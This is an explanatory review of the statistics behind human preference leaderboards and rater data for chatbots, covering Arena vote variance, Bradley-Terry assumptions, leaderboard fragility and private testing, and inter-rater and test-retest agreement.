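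Votes on Arena vary more than independent votes would. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found 1.71 times the expected variance in votes up to August 2024, and 1.13 times in a smaller set from 2025. If all of the excess is real, margins of error should be about 31% wider in the older data and 6% wider in the newer. Repeat voters or changes over time in what people ask could cause the excess.

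HUMAINE's 24,000 comparisons average only 63 per pair of models, far short of the 780 decisive votes needed to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power. Testing every pair directly would require about 295,000 decisive votes. The Bradley-Terry model needs fewer because it also uses indirect evidence from each pair's results against the other 26 models. If all the models were closely matched and compared equally often, and votes were independent, the standard error of the log-odds between any two would be about 0.07. A 55% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.20, or 2.8 standard errors, which is just enough for 80% power.

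### Whether one strength is enough

This saving depends on each model having a single strength that applies against every opponent. Bakshi and colleagues tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. Head-to-head results between closely related models were more lopsided than their strengths predicted. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

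When two versions of the same model were compared, the measured log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts, which would turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The effects were in the same direction in newer votes, but there were too few of these votes to establish each effect separately.

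A likely reason is that related models give similar responses, so raters compare them on the few details that differ. If one version is slightly more accurate and otherwise identical, most people who see a difference will prefer it. When the models are unrelated, raters weigh the same gain in accuracy against differences in tone, length and layout. Versions of one model also tie more often than unrelated models do (44% against 35%).

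Correcting for all this hardly changed the leaderboard's order. The correction matters more to a developer deciding whether to replace an old version of a model with a new one, because the leaderboard tends to understate how often users would choose the better version. The developer would do better to compare the two versions directly.

### Cycles

The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group can produce a cycle even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three models the same strength and predict a 50% win rate for each pair, although one model in each pair wins two thirds of the votes. *Multiple latent orderings better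 predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes the same mechanism for cycles in language models' choices.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle in an early set of human votes from Arena, among the small models RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. Chance can easily produce a cycle among closely matched models. In the same data, one model still beat all the others.

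A less obvious violation can put the wrong model first even without a cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example that works out roughly as follows, with 100 votes on each pair:

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

A beats both B and C but wins 120 votes in total, while B wins 128. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks by total wins, so it puts B first. Xing attributes this to some differences being easier to notice than others. Raters might notice C's clumsy style at once when comparing it with B, but miss most of A's advantage over C because it lies in facts they would have to check.

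Xing found departures of this general kind in about 15,000 decisive Arena votes, and they were larger than chance would produce. But Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new Arena votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry. Cycles are therefore a weak reason to distrust the broad order of a leaderboard, though they are a better reason to check two models' direct results before claiming that one beats the other.

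### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models and removed the most influential votes. They then refitted the ranking to confirm that the order had changed.

| Source of votes or results | Removed | Total | Share removed |
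|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, two votes determined which of two successive versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Such upsets affect the ranking most because they differ most from the results expected from the models' strengths. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both choices as untypical of what users would prefer.

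Huang and colleagues chose the two votes after seeing the outcome, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a confidence interval should already show. But in some arenas, a model that was the clear leader even by its confidence interval lost that status after the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

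Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because the benchmark uses expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, which leaves more room for large gaps between them. The basketball result shows that close contests can make a ranking fragile even when nobody disputes who won each game.

### Private testing and unequal sampling

Removing votes is a hypothetical test, but a leaderboard's own rules can also affect which model ranks first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The paper makes three main charges.

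"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for its charge that a few companies could enter many unreleased variants in Chatbot Arena under false names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Since every score includes some luck, the highest of many is likely to be too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

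Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals around these two scores overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. But picking the best of several scores exploits this noise. The main disagreement is about how much this raises the score. A summary in *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that testing ten variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, while the main text says that 20 variants add about 50. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

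Arena's estimate is plausible if it covers only the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about five or six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would typically score 2.25 standard errors too high, or 11 to 14 points. Real variants also differ in more than luck, and two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that testing finds the model best suited to Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of other users.

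In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

The second charge was unequal sampling. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on some days, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. More comparisons make a score more precise and give the developer more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those wins. It also said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

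Comparing some models more often than others doesn't necessarily bias their estimated strengths, but the evidence is mixed. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that, in a comparison of ranking systems, Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had been compared a similar number of times. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, handled uneven numbers better.

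Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort a ranking when users' requests change. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model that was good at Russian would have had little chance to benefit from that rise. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a change in tasks altered the order of the other three.

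Arena denied having a secret policy, saying that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It still promised changes and has made several. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, says that a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" after release until the model has received enough new votes. This directly addresses lucky scores, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough. It originally promised to require 2,000, and only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel.

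Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling. Reweighting can remove a bias in the scores, but it doesn't make a rarely shown model's score more precise or give its developer more data. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". The newer version mentions only adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience.

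Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit developers to, for example, three variants at a time, but Arena has done neither. Developers can still test several variants, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately, so outsiders can't tell how many variants a developer tested before a score was published.

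## How far raters agree with each other

A ranking averages thousands of votes, so it can be stable even if individual raters often disagree. Disagreement matters more for training, because a developer may be training a reward model on choices that another rater would have reversed. Researchers measure how often raters disagree by having several people judge the same two responses.

HUMAINE can't measure agreement between raters, since each of its conversations has only one rater. Prolific writes that when people pick a winner, "they mostly agree which response was stronger". Prolific must be inferring this from other patterns, such as its finding that a rater's history barely helps to predict which response wins.

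### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters make the same choice. It looks better than it is, because two people who both toss a coin agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each option. If both raters split their choices evenly between two options, $p_e$ is 50%. An observed agreement of 68% then gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36, which is 36% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

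Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some answers are missing, and it can count a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" as smaller than a disagreement about which response is better. When raters make plain choices and no answers are missing, the two measures give nearly the same number.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how far raters agree when they give numerical scores, such as on a slider. Scores vary because some responses are better, some raters are harsher and people are inconsistent. The ICC is the share of this variation that comes from differences between the responses.

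Correcting for chance, as kappa does, can make good agreement look poor when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question about completeness only 11.8% of the time, and their kappa was 0.411. That implies about 88% raw agreement, but two people who each said yes at that rate would agree 79% of the time by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers.

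### What 68% agreement can mean

If every rater independently picks the stronger response 80% of the time, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A majority vote of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, or about 90%. With nine raters, the majority is right 98% of the time. On these assumptions, 68% agreement is not a serious problem, because a few more votes per comparison would remove most of the errors.

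But the calculation assumes that one response is stronger, that all comparisons are equally difficult and that raters make mistakes independently. Raters would also agree 68% of the time if they were unanimous on 36% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest. Nine raters would then be no more useful than one, because neither response would be stronger in the comparisons they decided at random. Mistakes can also have a common cause. If a confident tone leads each rater to pick the less accurate response 70% of the time, a majority of nine will pick it 90% of the time.

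Raters who hold different values can produce the same 68%. If 80% of people always want a detailed answer and 20% always want a short one, two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time, and a majority of nine favours the detailed answer 98% of the time. Nobody has made a mistake, and the majority vote correctly reflects what most people want, but the detailed answer is still wrong for a fifth of them, however many people vote. This is a realistic worry for questions that involve values, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found widely differing preferences within each of the five countries they surveyed.

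The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether raters disagree because they have different values or because they judge inconsistently. Repeated judgements would help, because people with firm but different values should make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters who returned after three days preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time, so at least some disagreement between raters probably comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

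### Published figures

Reported agreement ranges from barely above chance to fairly high. It was near the bottom of that range in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), where 288 Prolific members compared 50 pairs of arguments and picked the more persuasive one, with no option to call a tie. Agreement was much higher in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where 428 Prolific members compared systems that answered questions in different ways. One system replied in ordinary chat text, while another built an interactive page, such as a piano practice tool.

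Two further studies fall between judging by taste and following rules. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs under a protocol with four set criteria. The table also includes two older figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites as typical of earlier results.

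| Study and year | Material | Raters | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Summaries | Labellers and researchers | 73–77% | – |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Chatbot responses | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | – |
| de Langis and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbot responses from Anthropic's data | 300 Prolific members, three per pair | – | Alpha 0.25 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | MultiPref | Four per pair | – | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
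| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | HelpSteer2 | Three to five per pair | – | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Chat text and interactive pages | 428 Prolific members, three per pair | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.525 |
| Bamberger and colleagues, 2026 | Persuasive arguments | 288 Prolific members | 56.0% | Alpha 0.118 |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, 2026 | Choices between two options | Several per pair | 72.1% | Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
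| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition*, 2026 | Pairs judged by four criteria | Three annotators | 70% unanimous | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

Much of the spread in agreement comes from how different the options were. Bamberger and colleagues' arguments differed little, since they all supported a ban on single-use plastics and were written by the same language model. The differences between Chen and colleagues' options were easy to see, and in one match-up the interactive page won 84% of the comparisons. Chen and colleagues' raters were also a select group, with degrees, regular experience of chatbots and more than 1,000 completed tasks each.

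Kappa also depends on how researchers record the answers. If every rater prefers system X to system Y 80% of the time, whatever the question, two raters agree 68% of the time. If researchers put the systems on random sides and record "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. If they record "X" or "Y", chance agreement is also 68% and kappa is zero. Chen and colleagues had raters choose between "Example 1" and "Example 2", so a general preference for interactive pages may account for much of their kappa of 0.525.

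Clear criteria probably explain why the annotators in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition* reached an agreement of 0.71. They were applying a rule, whereas HUMAINE raters can judge responses by whatever matters to them. A developer could raise agreement by giving raters stricter instructions, but the votes would then reflect raters' own preferences less.

OpenAI studied agreement on harder material in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For 140 prompts on subjects that divide people, 982 raters ranked three responses, two of which were rewrites of the third. The post shows the rate of agreement between raters only as a dotted line on a chart, but it does report how well scores based on criteria from an earlier group of raters predicted the new rankings. The scores predicted the crowd better than individuals, matching the crowd's average order about 75% of the time and an individual's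 choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time.

### How many raters a comparison needs

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM and recruited 106 people in the US through Prolific. Half read the responses and half heard them as synthetic speech, and everyone scored them on PRISM's slider, which runs from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden. After exclusions, each response had about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech.

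For text, the ICC of a single rating was 0.241, so about three quarters of the variation had nothing to do with which response the rater was scoring. The average of about nine ratings had a reliability of 0.738. A standard formula connects the two. If one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.241$, reliability is 0.49 for three raters, 0.56 for four and 0.74 for nine. Reliability is commonly called moderate from 0.5 and good from 0.75, so the value for nine raters is just below good. Audio ratings were slightly more reliable, at 0.806 for nine raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

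The 0.74 may overstate how well raters agree when choosing between two responses. It covers 200 responses to 100 different messages, so some of the agreement may be about which messages got better responses, which doesn't help anyone choose between two responses to the same message. The study's alpha for plain choices was only 0.031 for text, but it doesn't resolve this because the researchers calculated it on raw position labels. They varied the order of the responses, so two people who preferred the same one could give opposite labels.

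A single rater's scores gave the same winner as the whole panel's on 76–78% of the prompts where GPT-4o scored the two responses far apart. Where GPT-4o scored them almost equally, agreement fell to 49–52%, no better than chance. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters on the clear cases and three on the others. Adding raters to close cases makes sense, but three won't settle a comparison if each one matches the panel only at chance level.

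The number of raters needed falls quickly as individual judgements become more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, individual grades from 0 to 4 had an alpha of 0.571 and panel averages had a reliability of 0.802, which is about what the formula predicts for three raters. A large panel can also produce a reliable average when individual raters agree very little. Bamberger and colleagues collected about 58 votes on each of their 50 pairs, enough to give the average a reliability of nearly 0.9 despite an alpha of 0.118.

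Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, studied whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more raters per item. They simulated evaluations with up to 50,000 items and up to 500 raters per item, based on real judgements of toxic, offensive or unsafe text. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and researchers often needed more than ten. But when the goal was only to match the majority's verdict, adding items helped more than adding raters. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 judgements in total could be enough. These figures may not apply exactly to preferences between chatbots.

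The same trade-off applies to a leaderboard. Suppose researchers want to know how often one model beats another equally strong one, and can collect 900 votes. If they collect nine votes on each of 100 pairs of responses, and kappa between raters is 0.36, the design effect is $1 + 8 \times 0.36 = 3.88$. The 900 votes then give an estimate only as precise as about 230 votes on separate pairs would. HUMAINE's single rater per conversation is therefore efficient for ranking models but poorly suited to finding out which responses divide people, because that requires many votes on the same pair.

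### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in comparisons where raters preferred different responses, leaving out those in which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. This left 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

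The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 examples in each collection. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new examples from each collection, and an example could have several causes. The table shows the share of examples with each of the most common causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
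| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common source of disagreement between raters in both collections. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and raters could reasonably want either. In an ambiguous case, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other printed the prompt that a real server would show.

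Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of disagreements between raters, and that developers are wrong to treat disagreement as noise. When they trained reward models in the standard ways, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed.

The examples are good evidence that many disagreements are reasonable, but the 75% figure is less reliable. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so the researchers could find a plausible stylistic reason for a disagreement even when a rater was careless. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. And they left out pairs with only slight preferences, which removed many of the close calls where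 raters are most likely to choose at random.

The mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25, which corresponds to about 62% agreement between raters. Raters' choices on the study's 1,000 pairs matched the original choices in Anthropic's data 59% of the time, close to Anthropic's own figure of 63%.

The mouse records also show the order in which raters read the text. In 54% of comparisons, raters returned to a section they had already left, most often the response they went on to choose. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to reread a section (p = 0.001). Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses (p = 0.002), which happened in about 18% of comparisons.

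A single return is probably a final check on a favourite, while looping suggests that the rater can't decide. De Langis and colleagues associate re-reading with higher-quality judgements, but the study doesn't show that telling people to re-read would improve agreement. How close the responses are in quality could explain both behaviours, since raters may check an obvious winner once and agree on it, but loop between two close responses and disagree. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, which fits the same explanation.

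Skimming didn't predict disagreement. Raters who agreed with each other had uncovered 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had uncovered 57%. This is only partly reassuring, because raters tend to skip the ends of responses and can agree while missing the same mistake there.

### Age, country and individual taste

If people disagree because their tastes differ, their age or background might predict the difference. HUMAINE's findings on this seem to conflict. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within a demographic group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and second and tenth among Britons of the same ages. Yet Prolific later reported that demographics explain about 1%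 of how people judge.

Prolific found that demographic group predicts about 1% of the variation in how much raters write in their optional comments. The association between demographics and judging style, meaning whether a rater's four narrower answers all support the overall winner, tie or contradict it, had a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Neither figure measures which response people choose, so a model could be far more popular with young people even if young and old wrote equally long comments and judged in the same style.

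Prolific explains the conflict by saying that demographics are weak predictors for one person but have real effects on averages. This explanation is sound, even though the 1% is the wrong figure to support it. Suppose a model wins 53% of its comparisons among younger raters and 47% among older ones, with equal numbers of each. Age then explains only

$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.25} = 0.0036$$

or 0.36%, of the variance in individual votes. Now suppose that the 28 models' win rates are evenly spread from 35% to 65%, about 1.1 percentage points apart. A difference of three points from the overall average would move the model nearly three places.

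Chance can move a model's rank almost as far. Each model had only about 130 to 190 comparisons per stratum, or about 260 to 380 per age group, which combines a British and an American stratum. The standard error of a model's win rate in an age group is therefore about three points. With models 1.1 points apart, sampling noise alone would typically move a model by about two places. For a single stratum, such as Britons over 55, the standard error is about four points, so Magistral's fifth place in one country and tenth in the other may not reflect any difference between the countries.

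This estimate is probably too high for the published 2.8, because HUMAINE's partial pooling shrinks uncertain group differences before it ranks the models. The smaller shifts for ethnicity and politics also suggest that age has a real effect, since those groups had similar amounts of data and should have been about as noisy. But partial pooling shrinks age differences less when age appears to matter, which also leaves more noise in them. This could explain some of the gap between 2.8 and 1.3.

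Anyone with the published votes could estimate how much of the shift is noise by randomly shuffling the raters' age labels and refitting the ranking many times. Most of the 2.8-place shift would be real if shuffled labels typically produced a shift of one place, but mostly noise if they typically produced a shift of two. Prolific's leaderboard already gives each model an overall "expected rank" with an interval, and similar intervals for each group would help readers see which differences to ignore.

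In the current run of 51 models, Prolific reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Differences shared by related models are harder to attribute to chance, because sampling noise would not usually move several models from one family in the same direction.

Prolific thinks judging style will explain disagreement better than demographics. Among the most frequently compared pairs of models, the winner's share of votes differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. But Prolific infers a rater's style from the same answers that record the choice, so it acknowledges that a style describes a judgement rather than predicting it. It is now asking past raters to complete psychological questionnaires, which could test whether anything measured before the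 vote explains disagreement better than age or country.

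## Whether a rater makes the same choice twice

Showing raters the same comparison again later helps separate a rater's own inconsistency from differences in taste between raters. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated comparisons on which a rater makes the same choice both times.

Inconsistency lowers both test-retest agreement and agreement between raters, while differences in taste lower only agreement between raters. If raters make each choice independently of their earlier ones, they can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. Suppose two raters agree on 63% of comparisons, the figure Anthropic reported for its crowdworkers and researchers. If each rater repeats only 68% of their own choices, inconsistency accounts for 32 of the 37 percentage points of disagreement and taste for five. If each repeats 95%, inconsistency accounts for five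 points and taste for 32. The first case would be hard to reconcile with Zhang, Wang and colleagues' view that individual preferences influence more than 75% of disagreements.

### How to test it

A repeat test needs a delay, because a rater who sees the same pair a minute later may remember the first answer and stick to it. But if the delay is too long, people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Researchers should also hide the earlier choice and swap which response appears on the left, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

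*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* followed most of this procedure. Eight people rated how alike two responses were, from 1 to 5, and each saw three pairs again with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never changed a rating by more than one point. But they were judging similarity rather than preference, and the repeats came within a single session.

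*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items during ordinary data collection, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that uses reward models.) In the paper's example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. For important datasets, the paper suggests having the same people judge 20–30% of the items again after a week or two.

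Even twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. A rater who would repeat 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score anything from 50% to 90%. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who chooses at random if careful raters score 95%, but not if they score 70%. HUMAINE had just over two votes per person, so it could only measure the consistency of its raters as a group.

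### Ten raters after three days

The most direct evidence on chatbot preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026. Participants recruited through Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but only one used personal information about the participant. The researchers chose pairs that differed substantially.

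Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true figure is plausibly between about 57% and 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people, some of whom are probably more consistent than others. One would expect the gap between "much better" and "slightly better", but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The result for slight preferences is also compatible with choosing at random.

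The 24 failures may not all be reversals, since someone who moved from a slight preference to "about the same" also did not prefer the same response twice. But strong preferences seem to be over-represented among the repeats, where they made up 61% of the first verdicts. In the whole study, the researchers kept only 291 of 673 preferences (43%) as clear ones. If strong preferences had made up 43% of the repeats, the overall repeat rate would be about 65%.

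The researchers used only these 291 pairs for their reward model because they thought the slight preferences were too inconsistent. This is a reasonable precaution, but it relies on only 29 repeats to justify discarding more than half of the preferences.

No larger study seems to have asked people to repeat their choices between chatbot responses after several days. The repeat rate of more than 90% in *PARIKSHA* is a good reason not to treat 68% as the rate for raters in general, although it does not show whether preferences last for days. The rate probably depends a lot on the delay, the question and how different the responses are.

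### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow an explanation from survey research for why people change their answers. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no opinion on the question. Later researchers suggested that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

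Other people form a preference only when asked for one, and they base it on whatever stands out at the time. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with 10% mortality, although the two are the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted raters' answers into four kinds and looked for examples in PRISM, where raters score responses on a slider. They found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same response, from the same model and to the same message, differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points.

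| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example of the scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A response that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
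| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but this percentage doesn't apply to PRISM's scores as a whole, because the researchers had selected cases where the scores conflicted. If raters had scored 440 identical items twice and been consistent on all but these 44, non-attitudes would make up about 6% of the items. Ghafouri and colleagues say that their method can't estimate how common each kind is.

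The median PRISM rater reportedly gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar items, but this is also a poor measure of how often a rater makes the same choice twice. The figure seems to come from about 44,000 pairs of scores. PRISM has only 68,371 scored responses, so most of those pairs can hardly be two scores for the same response.

The sorting into four kinds is partly a matter of definition. The researchers called an answer a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reason to prefer such a response more on one occasion than another. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages fell into this group, as did seven of the eight factual ones. The researchers treat the link between content and kind as support for their scheme, but they had partly used content to assign the kinds.

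Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. After the first round, PRISM shows two responses from the same model side by side, and short responses are sometimes identical. A rater is unlikely to have typed the same remark about insurrections in two separate conversations, so the 63 and the 85 may well be scores for two identical responses on the same screen. If so, the rater scored identical responses differently while seeing them together, which is different from changing one's mind over time. Someone could check this by looking up each score's conversation and round.

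A repeated "Hello" is more plausible, since people often open several conversations that way. But PRISM's raters score an opening response alongside responses from other models, so a rater with steady tastes might give the same plain greeting 100 next to three dull ones and 50 next to a charming one.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether wording changes people's judgements. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to an AI model were. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 cases and within 15 points of each other in 70.8%.

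The average hides large differences between the three pairs:

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many people rated the two versions very differently, but the changes cancelled out and the averages were almost equal. Instability like this has little effect on a ranking based on averages. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction, and adding more raters wouldn't correct that. Alternatively, the requests may not have been quite equivalent, since one mentioned "ignoring alarms" and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, and some people may have had a reason to find the first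 more worrying.

Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness is more doubtful. Raters with above-median inconsistency judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the others, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But here inconsistency meant how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, and not how much they varied when a request was repeated. A theme can contain both mild and serious requests, which ought to get different ratings. Strict raters may also look consistent because ratings near 100, the top of the scale, have little room to vary.

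Inattention is a simpler explanation for all these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, and that they vary with content and wording. This rules out raters who never read anything as the cause, but not lapses by usually careful raters, whose attention may slip more often on dull content such as greetings.

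Inattention and the lack of a preference need different remedies. Developers can reduce inattention with better pay, shorter sessions or stricter screening. These measures would not give a rater a preference between two equally good greetings, so it is better to let raters call a tie in such cases or to leave the comparison out.

### HUMAINE's 66% limit

HUMAINE has no repeated comparisons, but Prolific has tried to predict the choices of HUMAINE's raters. Prolific measured the length, structure, hedging and sycophancy of the responses, had an AI judge score their quality, and trained models to predict the winner from these measures. Accuracy peaked at about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the models changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and a method that represents the text's meaning as a list of numbers reached only 59%.

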